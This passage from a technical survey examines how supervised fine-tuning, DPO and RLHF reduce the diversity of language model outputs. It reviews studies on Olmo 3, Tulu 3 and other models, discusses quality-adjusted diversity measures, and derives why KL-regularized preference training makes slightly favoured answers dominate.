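The effect was weaker on other topics. For nostalgia, the most common comparison made up between 16% and 31% of answers, depending on the model. The experiment covers metaphors on five topics, so it shows that pretraining can cause this kind of convergence but not how much of the usual gap pretraining explains. For time, the most common comparison was a river in one base model and a thief in two, whereas rivers dominate among finished assistants. Later training may therefore make different models' answers more alike, although the prompts were not the same.

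Deng and colleagues suggest that pretraining could also matter because it combines millions of writers into one distribution, whereas each person draws on a small and distinctive part of human knowledge. Combining writers cannot explain the gap in first ideas by itself. If a model gave each idea exactly as often as people give it first, a thousand sessions would contain about as many different first ideas as a thousand people would give. To produce fewer, the model has to favour common ideas more than people do. Post-training could cause that, and so could pretraining text in which stock answers appear more often than in people's own thinking.

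Models may also resemble each other because they share synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models. If two companies train on answers from the same older model, their models may resemble it and each other. Jiang and colleagues mention this and shared data sources as possible explanations, but leave the cause open. Synthetic data also makes the cause of narrowing harder to identify, because if preference training narrowed the older model, its effects could pass into a new model whose developer used no preference training.

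To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need to give the same task to people and to versions of a model with and without that training. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) came close to this design in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. They compared existing results from people with results from five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters. Each pair had an "aligned" model with preference training and an "unaligned" one without it.

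One task was to give the colour most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". People chose from 88 colours on a screen and answered twice for each of 199 words. The models wrote colour codes, also twice per word, for 150 simulated participants. To make these participants differ, the researchers raised the temperature or put varied text before the question, such as a description of a person's age, home town and job.

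The score for each word compares two quantities. One is how different a participant's own two colours look (W, for within), and the other is how different the colours from separate participants look (B, for between). The researchers averaged this over participants:

d = |W − B| / √2

If one person's answers typically differ by 10 and different people's answers by 40, the score is about 21. If a model's answers differ by 40 in both cases, the score is zero, because the simulated participants have no stable views. A higher temperature can therefore make the answers more varied without making the participants differ more from one another.

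People scored 15.82, and every model scored lower. Preference training was associated with a further drop of about 0.5 on average, although the Gemma models did not follow this pattern when the researchers varied the temperature. The drop is statistically clear but small compared with the human score, so most of the gap between models and people probably has other causes.

The second task was to judge which of two things was more like a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that a group held more than one conception of the same thing. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most models scored well below people, though a few unaligned ones reached the human level. Preference training was associated with an average drop of 0.08. People disagreed more about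 politicians than about animals, but models generally did not. Because the task supplies the options, it measures only differences in judgement.

The comparison between aligned and unaligned models has several weaknesses. Llama 2, the only unaligned model that was a true base model, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both tasks. The other "unaligned" models had all been fine-tuned in other ways, and one had received some reinforcement learning. Llama 2 also belonged to the only pair that used human preference labels, so the remaining pairs test training on AI preferences. In two of those pairs, different developers fine-tuned the two models from the same base, and differences in the example answers used for fine-tuning could account for some of the drop.

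## Which training stage removes the variety

Murthy and colleagues found that preference training was associated with only a small further drop in variety, but the models in each pair they compared often differed in other ways. A cleaner test is to follow one model through its training and measure how varied its answers are after each stage.

Early studies disagreed about which stage was responsible. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) tested a series of models after each step of a typical training pipeline. It measured variety in next-token predictions separately from variety among complete answers, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), O'Mahony and colleagues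 traced the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step, while Peeperkorn and colleagues traced the collapse in story writing to DPO.

For reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) pointed to supervised fine-tuning. As fine-tuning made a single attempt more accurate, the chance that at least one of several attempts was right fell quickly, and reinforcement learning did not restore it. These studies used different models, tasks and training data, any of which could explain why their results differ.

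### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues used the copies of Olmo 3 that its developers release after each training stage. They tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters each: the base model and 12 from three lines of training.

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers followed, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
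- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three kinds of training, but their 2.2 million fine-tuning examples had no written reasoning and came from more sources, including three GPT models. DPO used about 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model.
- **RL-Zero** models skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards.

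The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions, and most had 500 prompts each. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers removed the written reasoning to compare only the final answers. Their main measure was the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's variety.

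| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

All models ran at temperature 0.6 with unlikely tokens removed. At a similar setting, Yang and colleagues found almost equal branching factors for a base and a post-trained model on exam questions. The large gap here shows that restricted sampling does not hide the narrowing on a wider range of tasks.

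The size of the loss still depends on the measure. Samuel and colleagues' count of distinct answers fell by about a third between the base and post-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, and the embedding distances fell by about two thirds, although the prompts and temperatures also differed. The study's Vendi scores, which Su and colleagues prefer to average pairwise distance, show the same pattern but don't independently confirm it, because they use the same embeddings.

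### Why the same method had different effects

The developers started Instruct's supervised fine-tuning from the Think model, which had already been through its own supervised fine-tuning. Variety fell from 100% to 38% in the Think fine-tuning, then rose 24 points to 62% when the developers fine-tuned that model again on the Instruct examples. The Instruct line's −38 is therefore the net change over both rounds, not the effect of the Instruct examples on the base model.

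Karouzos and colleagues attribute this recovery to the wider range of sources, and the steep fall in the Think line to having only two sources. Schaffelder and Gatt, in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, also found that fine-tuning on text from diverse models can preserve more of the variety in a model's outputs. But the Instruct examples differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning, and retraining a narrowed model may itself have an effect. Karouzos and colleagues did not test a model trained on the Instruct examples directly after pretraining, so the effect of those examples on a base model is unknown.

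DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points of variety in the Instruct line (37%) and 4 of the remaining 38 in the Think line (about 11%). The Think model had less variety left before DPO, but that explains only part of the difference, because DPO also removed a smaller share of it.

The researchers argue that DPO has little contrast to learn from when a model's answers have already narrowed, because the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model would usually write. If the model still gives varied answers, DPO can make the less usual ones much rarer. This explanation is plausible, but the two lines also used different preference pairs, and nobody swapped the pairs to check.

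The effect of DPO also varied by task. In the Instruct line, the average distance between answers fell from 0.282 to 0.083 on XSum, a news-summary task, and from 0.327 to 0.158 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. For stories it fell only from 0.276 to 0.225. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.078. A model can pass a check on the final number using only one method, as with the success labels that Ko and colleagues describe.

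Reinforcement learning may still reduce variety, despite RL-Zero's 93%. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% of answers right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Training that changes a model's abilities so little would probably leave most of its variety intact. And on Alpaca, a set of general requests, three of the six versions kept only about half of the base model's variety.

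A code model trained for more steps is a better test because training changed it a great deal, raising its success rate on HumanEval, a programming test, from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its answers were still slightly more varied overall than the base model's, although its correct programs closely resembled one another.

### What the finished models lost

The finished models varied their wording more than their content. On story prompts, a measure of variety based on word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, though part of this rise may come from base models repeating their own sentences, which lowers their score. Average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the Vendi score, which estimates how many of the 16 stories are effectively different, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A language model judge still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's about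 97% of the time.

Both finished models lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, a set of prompts on contested topics. The Think model lost 79% on TruthfulQA, which Karouzos and colleagues also treat as value-laden, although most of its questions have a correct answer. The loss on XSum was 80%, so large losses were not limited to questions about values.

Embedding distances also cannot identify which views disappeared, so the researchers used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. A score of 0 means the answers imply each other, 1 means they are neutral, and a higher score means contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, the base model's answers scored 1.09, Think's scored 1.04 and Instruct's scored 0.95. Think still contradicted itself across samples, but this could reflect either different stances or incoherence.

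To test whether written reasoning causes the narrowing by leading the model to the same conclusion each time, the researchers made the Think models answer without it. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 75%, but the distance between final answers barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. On PRISM, the distance rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. Most of the narrowing therefore seems to come from how training changed the model's parameters, not from reasoning before an answer.

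The paper's measurements for summaries contradict its conclusion that variety did not recover on any task. On TL;DR, a task of summarising online posts, removing the reasoning doubled the average distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Quality also fell. The judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it, so some of the extra variety may come from bad summaries. The test also covers only final answers, so it does not show whether the reasoning became less varied.

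### How much narrowing remained among correct answers

Some loss of variety is welcome, because wrong answers can differ in many ways and a model that makes fewer errors loses that variety. For six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured the average distance between answers, both for all answers and for correct ones only. If the distance falls by 0.10 among all answers and by 0.06 among correct ones, about 60% of the loss remains when wrong answers are excluded. The last column below applies this calculation to the finished Instruct model.

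| Task | All answers: base to Instruct | Correct answers: base to Instruct | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
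| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's summary gives somewhat lower shares of 83% for IFEval and 57% to 64% for mathematics. Its figure of 38% for MBPP does not match the measurements and may instead be the share due to errors.

The HumanEval result needs particular caution because the base model's figure for correct answers comes from a small and probably easy subset of the problems. The model solved only about 23 of the 164 even once in 16 tries.

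The absolute amount of variety is also small in mathematics. On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers amounted to only 1.7 effectively different ones, compared with 1.3 for the Think model. But even modest variety was useful when the researchers used voting, which takes the most common answer from 16 attempts. Voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, while the Think model gained 0.4 points. On MATH-Algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model. Variety among correct answers may not explain the whole difference, since voting also depends on how often the model repeats the same wrong answer.

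### Supervised fine-tuning copies the variety of its examples

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested supervised fine-tuning without any preference training after it. They pretrained three small models, fine-tuned them on a standard set of example answers, and had them write stories. A language model then labelled features of the stories, such as location, genre and the main character's name, and the researchers measured the variety of these labels by their entropy. In the largest model (2.5 billion parameters), average entropy fell from 8.56 to 6.88 after fine-tuning.

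Answers became less varied when models were fine-tuned on more examples or fit those examples more closely. The researchers tested the effect of the examples directly by fine-tuning models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, each spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on stories with more varied topics produced more varied topics. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model both a manner of answering and how often each kind of answer appears in the examples.

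This can happen with quite specific ideas. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

Springer and colleagues also compared released base and post-trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones, possibly because they copy their narrow training examples more closely. These comparisons cover each developer's whole post-training process, so they do not isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. In the researchers' own models, entropy fell by 1.4, 1.8 and 1.7 from smallest to largest, so the loss did not increase steadily with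 size.

Their remedy separates choosing an idea from writing about it. During pretraining, short labels for topics, people, places and other features appear before each passage. During fine-tuning, the model still sees such labels, but almost none of the training updates come from predicting them, so the example answers have little direct influence on which labels it chooses. When used, the model first generates labels and then writes a response to fit them. For one "Once upon a time" story, the labels specified Baghdad and a character named Mir Hussein. For the largest model, this method closed about 85% of the gap in variety with the base model, with similar scores on standard tests. Fine-tuning can therefore improve answers while reducing variety much less than it usually does.

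Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, go further and show that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety. Their measure is the probability C that two independent answers match. For simple choices, C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. They compare the model's distribution q with the human distribution p:

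average C(q) − C(p) = variance + ‖b‖² + 2p·b

The average is over repeated training runs, and b is the average difference between the model's probabilities and the human ones. The variance between runs and the squared size of b can only make answers match more often. The last term can be negative and can outweigh both.

Suppose 90% of people answer yes and 10% answer no, so two people match with probability 0.82. If a model always splits evenly between yes and no, two of its answers match with probability 0.5. Here b is −0.4 for yes and +0.4 for no, the variance is zero, ‖b‖² is 0.32 and 2p·b is −0.64. The total is −0.32, so the model's answers are more varied than people's.

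In experiments with three large opinion surveys, three of four post-trained models started out too narrow, with typical matching probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 or more human answers, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could make a model narrower. For the one model that began near the human level, the matching probability rose to 2.2 times that level on one survey before it recovered. On programming problems, two models began more varied than human programmers and two began less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

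The surveys supplied the possible answers, so only the programming test gives evidence about what a model would propose by itself. In both cases, the researchers fine-tuned on answers from many people, whereas developers often use examples from a handful of models, as the Olmo 3 team did.

### The argument that RLHF is not especially to blame

The forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* anticipated part of this in 2023. It reported that text-davinci-002, which had only supervised fine-tuning, favoured the number 97, while text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, did not.

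The post also gave a theoretical reason to expect RLHF to preserve much of the starting model's variety. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model's probabilities, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually does not.

A commenter replied that token probabilities may not show how similar whole answers are, a weakness that the branching factor shares. The commenter cited a model, described by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that ended every story with a wedding party. The commenter also found that text-davinci-003 wrote poems that read like greeting cards, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and forms. O'Mahony and colleagues address the same problem by distinguishing token predictions from complete answers.

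The argument about the penalty holds only if the model stays close to the starting model. Skobelev and colleagues prove a related result: the difference between two models' matching probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence between them, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the divergence is 0.01, the matching probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. At 1 or above, the bound allows any difference. If supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed the starting model, staying close to it preserves the narrowness.

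Later evidence supports the post's claim that supervised fine-tuning can cause severe collapse without RLHF, but not the stronger idea that preference training causes no further loss. DPO removed more than a third of the remaining variety in Olmo 3's Instruct line, even though its objective has a KL penalty built in. Variety rose slightly during the Think line's reinforcement learning, which had no KL penalty. The penalty therefore does not guarantee variety, and a model can sometimes keep its variety without one.

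The post also cites an example in the GPT-4 technical report of RLHF making a model's predictions more concentrated, but it identifies no strong reason why RLHF should narrow a model more than fine-tuning does. Researchers have since proposed reasons based on how the training objective rewards a slightly favoured answer.

### What preference training removes by itself

The best evidence on preference training comes from comparing the same model just before and just after it. In Olmo 3, variety fell by 23 points in one line of models and by 4 in the other.

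In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) found that variety also fell in the earlier OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, first after supervised fine-tuning, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. They sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts and measured how well a separate base model could predict each answer when given the others. They counted answers that remained hard to predict as more varied, but lowered the score for implausible text. This method does not rely on embeddings, so it avoids one weakness of the Olmo 3 measurements.

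Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the task. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers that all had the same meaning. DPO also halved variety on TruthfulQA in Olmo 3's Instruct line. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Robert Kirk's study found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following.

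These figures can't be used to assign each training stage a fixed share of the lost variety. Both Olmo 3 lines with supervised fine-tuning ended at a similar level, so DPO might have removed much more from the Think line if it had come first. No model in the study received preference training directly after pretraining. The small loss of 4 points shows only DPO's effect on a model that was already narrow.

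Preference training may also affect a model indirectly, through synthetic data. Some of Instruct's fine-tuning examples came from GPT-4, which was trained with RLHF, so part of the effect listed under supervised fine-tuning in the stage table may come from GPT-4's preference training. A GPT model also judged some of Instruct's preference pairs, so DPO's effect does not show what training on human raters' choices alone would have done.

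On PRISM's contested questions, the Instruct line lost 65% of the base model's variety before DPO, and DPO removed another 11 percentage points. At least in this model family, most of the narrowing on such questions came before training on preference pairs.

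## How much of the loss is only the removal of bad answers

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are bad, as in the combat sport example. Training that removes such answers lowers the variety score and improves the model. If most of the measured narrowing comes from removing bad answers, it is little cause for alarm. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, recommend measuring variety of meaning only in texts that meet a basic quality standard.

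In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) separate two changes that a single variety score combines. They divide the possible answers to a request into good ones, which satisfy it, and bad ones, which don't. A model's quality is the total probability it gives to good answers, and an ideal model would spread that probability evenly among them. Training can raise quality by moving probability from the bad answers to all the good ones, or by putting nearly all of it on one good answer.

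Suppose a request has eight good answers and 100 bad ones. A base model puts 40% of its probability on the good answers and 60% on the bad ones, spread evenly within each group. Its effective number of answers, calculated as in the Vendi score, is about 71. Training that only removes the bad answers lowers this to 8. If training also puts 90% of the probability on one good answer, the number falls to about 1.7. Most of the total drop comes from removing answers users would not want, but the smaller drop from 8 to 1.7 takes away most of the useful choice.

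### One long answer in place of several short ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that post-training mostly drops unhelpful content and combines the useful content of several base-model answers into one. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 50 open-ended questions and 434 short questions on controversial topics. On the open-ended set, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question was 11% for the base model and 34% for the chat model. The chat answers were nearly four times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.94 out of 5, compared with 3.08 for the base model.

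To test whether training had removed anything useful, the researchers sampled five base-model answers for each chat answer. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat answer covered the information in each base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with information missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, which suggests that training had not suppressed many useful ideas.

The researchers found the same pattern when they measured coverage by shared words, but that measure can understate coverage when one answer is much longer than the other. If all 20 different words in a base answer appear among the 200 in a chat answer, the overlap is only 10%, even though the chat answer may cover everything in the base answer. GPT-4's ratings are therefore the better evidence.

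However, those ratings apply to whole answers. A rambling answer that contains one good idea gets a low helpfulness score, so the ratings don't measure the loss of that idea. Samuel and colleagues' rewriting experiment suggests that this matters, because they recovered usable ideas from base-model answers by changing only the style.

On the controversial questions, GPT-4 also sorted answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model usually took one side, while the chat model usually presented both and did so more consistently. The chat model's answers varied less from one another, but each covered more positions. That is often an improvement for someone who asks only once. However, one of the questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and giving both sides equal weight there would be false balance.

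A single answer that surveys several positions can replace several one-sided answers, but this doesn't work for requests such as jokes, where one joke can't replace ten. Lake and colleagues found no evidence that training had systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but they caution against extending this finding to high-stakes settings. Their method also can't detect views that the base model lacks.

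### Counting only the answers that pass

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, build the objection into a measure. Their effective semantic diversity counts only answers that pass a quality bar, and counts answers with the same meaning once:

effective semantic diversity = different valid answers / all answers sampled

A preference-trained model can score higher than its base model on this measure while scoring lower on raw variety. In this invented example, each model answers the same request ten times.

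| | Base model | Preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers, good or bad | 10 | 6 |
| Answers that pass the quality bar | 3 | 9 |
| Different answers among those that pass | 3 | 5 |
| Raw diversity | 10/10 = 1.0 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 3/10 = 0.3 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

The preference-trained model repeats itself even among its good answers, and only five of the nine are distinct. It still gives a larger number of distinct good answers than the model without preference training, because three times as many of its answers pass.

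The ranking of the two models can reverse again with more samples. Suppose the preference-trained model can give only eight different good answers, while 30% of the base model's answers are both good and different from its earlier ones. After 100 tries, the base model has given 30 different good answers and the preference-trained model at most eight. The preference-trained model is better for a person who reads a few replies, but the base model may be better for a program that can test thousands and discard the failures. Shypula and colleagues used 32 answers per request, and they call for research on whether some models run out of new programs sooner than others.

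The main test used 108 programming tasks that describe the input but leave open what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs. Preference-trained models had higher effective diversity than both base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning. Among valid programs, they produced more duplicates than the supervised-only models, but they wrote enough additional valid programs to make up for it. This criterion for validity is objective but very easy to meet, since a program that returns its input unchanged would pass.

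For stories, the researchers used 100 writing prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini score each story's quality and each pair's similarity from 0 to 1. A pair's effective diversity is the product of its two quality scores, multiplied by one minus its similarity score. The table gives the average scores, multiplied by 100, for versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model when the prompt contained no examples.

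| Version | Quality | Raw diversity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Meta's post-trained version | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Raw diversity fell by more than half between the base model and the DPO version, while effective diversity nearly doubled. Supervised fine-tuning produced the whole gain in effective diversity. DPO then raised quality and cut variety by amounts that roughly cancelled out.

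Post-training can increase the number of usable, different stories, but whether preference training adds to what supervised fine-tuning achieves is much less certain. The paper's statistical summary reports that preference training increased effective diversity in stories compared with both base models and supervised fine-tuning, but the detailed results do not fit that summary well. DPO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning in six of 12 matched comparisons and lower in the other six. The Tulu models usually scored higher than their base models, but Meta's own post-trained models scored lower than theirs in 10 of 12 comparisons.

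### Which requests call for varied answers

A model that always gives the same correct answer to a sum has lost nothing. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort requests into eight kinds and specify which differences between answers matter for each.

| Kind of request | Example | Useful variety |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
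| Many right answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | Different outcomes |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Different methods |
| Practical or design problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Different solutions |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Different factual perspectives |
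| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Different plots, genres or other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Different views |

In a small study, 11 people judged whether pairs of GPT-4o answers differed in a meaningful way, and 11 others judged the same pairs using a definition of meaningful difference for that kind of request. The two groups' verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the definitions seem to match differences that people notice anyway. Language model judges given the definitions correlated with the first group at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. Some published variety scores may therefore count differences that users don't care about, or miss ones that they do.

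Encouraging variety does harm on questions with one right answer. High temperatures and general instructions to answer differently led models to give about two different answers in five tries, at least one of which had to be wrong. When the instructions specified that the question had only one right answer, the three commercial models gave the same answer on every try.

Jain and colleagues also question whether more varied answers have to be worse. When they measured variety by vocabulary and quality by a reward model's score, GPT-4o's more varied answers looked considerably worse. When they used their own definitions of variety and had language models grade each answer against a checklist for that request, the difference in quality almost disappeared. They changed both measures at once, so it is unclear which change mattered more. They also prompted finished models for more variety, so their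 results do not show what those models lost in training. But if GPT-4o can give more varied answers of similar quality, it does not need to be as narrow as it usually is to answer well.

### Who decides that an answer is bad

A measurement of effective diversity is reliable only if its quality bar is. For a program, the bar can be whether the code runs, but stories and advice have to be judged, and all four of these studies used a language model to judge them. That model may well have similar preferences to a reward model. If it does, and preference training makes an option rare because raters dislike it, the judge will probably give that option a low score too, and the analysis will count its loss as the removal of a bad answer.

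Suppose a base model sometimes suggests that the tenant with the leaking roof organise the other tenants to withhold rent, and the post-trained model never does. A judge that favours caution might score this suggestion well below a letter from a lawyer, and the filter would then count losing the suggestion as an improvement. A tenants' organiser and a landlord would set different thresholds for a bad answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that when people's values differ, uniform answers inevitably favour some of those values over others.

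The formula for stories has the same weakness. Two stories with quality scores of 0.9 each and a similarity of 0.2 contribute 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. If the judge gives one of them 0.4 because it is strange, the pair contributes only 0.29. In West and Potts's poetry contest, a threshold based on pleasantness would exclude much of the base model's originality, which a threshold based on originality would keep.

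Shypula and colleagues acknowledge that scores from a language model judge are harder to interpret than the results of testing whether code works, and that models may be able to earn high scores without writing better. It is not obvious which way this biases the results, because one of their scoring guides rewards tidy paragraphs and a plot with a conflict and a resolution, but also originality and the avoidance of clichés.

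This reply does not apply to every answer that a filter rejects. Lake and colleagues show one base-model answer that is a block of computer data, which hardly anyone would want in reply to an ordinary question. A low standard, such as being coherent and on topic, depends little on the judge's values. The problem grows as the standard rises from answering the question to being the kind of answer people like. Researchers could test for it by repeating an analysis with several standards, or with judges who disagree about what good advice looks like. For plans, they could check whether the plan works.

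### Where the objection holds

The removal of bad answers explains all of the loss for questions with one right answer. It also explains part of the loss for problems that allow several correct answers or methods, but on five of the six checkable tasks, at least 60% of Olmo 3's narrowing remained among correct answers.

The idea that preference training removes only bad answers fails most clearly for simple open choices. Every US state is a correct answer to a request for a US state, so if a model nearly always says California, the answers it has stopped giving were also correct. The same is true of requests for a random number, and in neither case does anyone have to judge the quality of the answers.

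In creative writing, part of the loss is the removal of bad answers, because many base-model stories are poor. But standard preference training also seems to make some answers rare even though they would meet the usual quality threshold. Pan and colleagues report that adding a reward for variety gave more varied answers than standard training, without lower quality scores from GPT-4o. Samuel and colleagues also increased variety by training on answers of similar quality. Studies like these cannot count the answers that the threshold itself unfairly excludes.

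The objection is hardest to assess for advice and contested questions, because a quality score cannot settle which views deserve to be included. Such requests are common when people write about things that matter to them. Jain and colleagues sampled 50 prompts from one source whose contributors had been asked for prompts about something important to them or representing their values, and 38 were requests for advice or opinions.

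## How the training objective makes a slightly favoured option dominate

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even when raters are careful, the reward model reproduces their choices exactly and the training works perfectly. This is because the quantity that training maximises can turn a slight preference for one answer over another into a very large difference in how often the model gives them.

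### The objective and its solution

RLHF looks for the model with the highest value of

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a possible answer to a request, π(y) is the probability that the model gives it, and r(y) is its score from the reward model. The first sum, taken over all possible answers, is therefore the average reward. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the version that has had supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model from that copy:

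KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The KL divergence between the two models is zero if the new model gives each answer as often as the old one does, and it grows as the new model shifts probability to answers that the old one rarely gave. The training objective multiplies this divergence by β, so a small β means a weak penalty.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the best possible model by moving the reward inside the logarithm. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the objective becomes

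J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The terms in square brackets don't sum to one, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, π*. The objective is then β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The ideal model takes each answer's reference probability, multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

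DPO aims at the same solution. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The last term is the same for any two answers to the same request, so it cancels when we subtract their rewards, and the model's probabilities imply a reward gap between them. DPO adjusts the model until these implied gaps predict the raters' choices as well as possible. If RLHF and DPO both fit the same preferences perfectly, they arrive at the same model.

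### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

Both methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward gap between two answers determines how often raters choose each one:

share of raters who prefer A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the trained model's odds of A over B are exp(0.41/β), or 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time.

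Someone who made five separate requests would have a 92% chance of seeing B at least once in the first case and an 8% chance in the second, although the raters' opinions are the same in both.

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The table gives the formula's results for other splits of opinion, again with a reference model that gives A and B equally often.

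| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A: β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The 50% row stays even at every β because the two options have equal scores. But a reward model will rarely give two different texts exactly the same score. If it wrongly scores one 0.05 higher, the odds at β = 0.01 become about 148 to 1 in favour of that text. A slight but consistent preference among raters, such as one for familiar wording, would have the same effect across many requests.

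The calculation also applies to options that a model can word in many ways, as long as every wording of an option gets the same reward. The probability of each wording is then multiplied by the same number, and so is the option's total probability.

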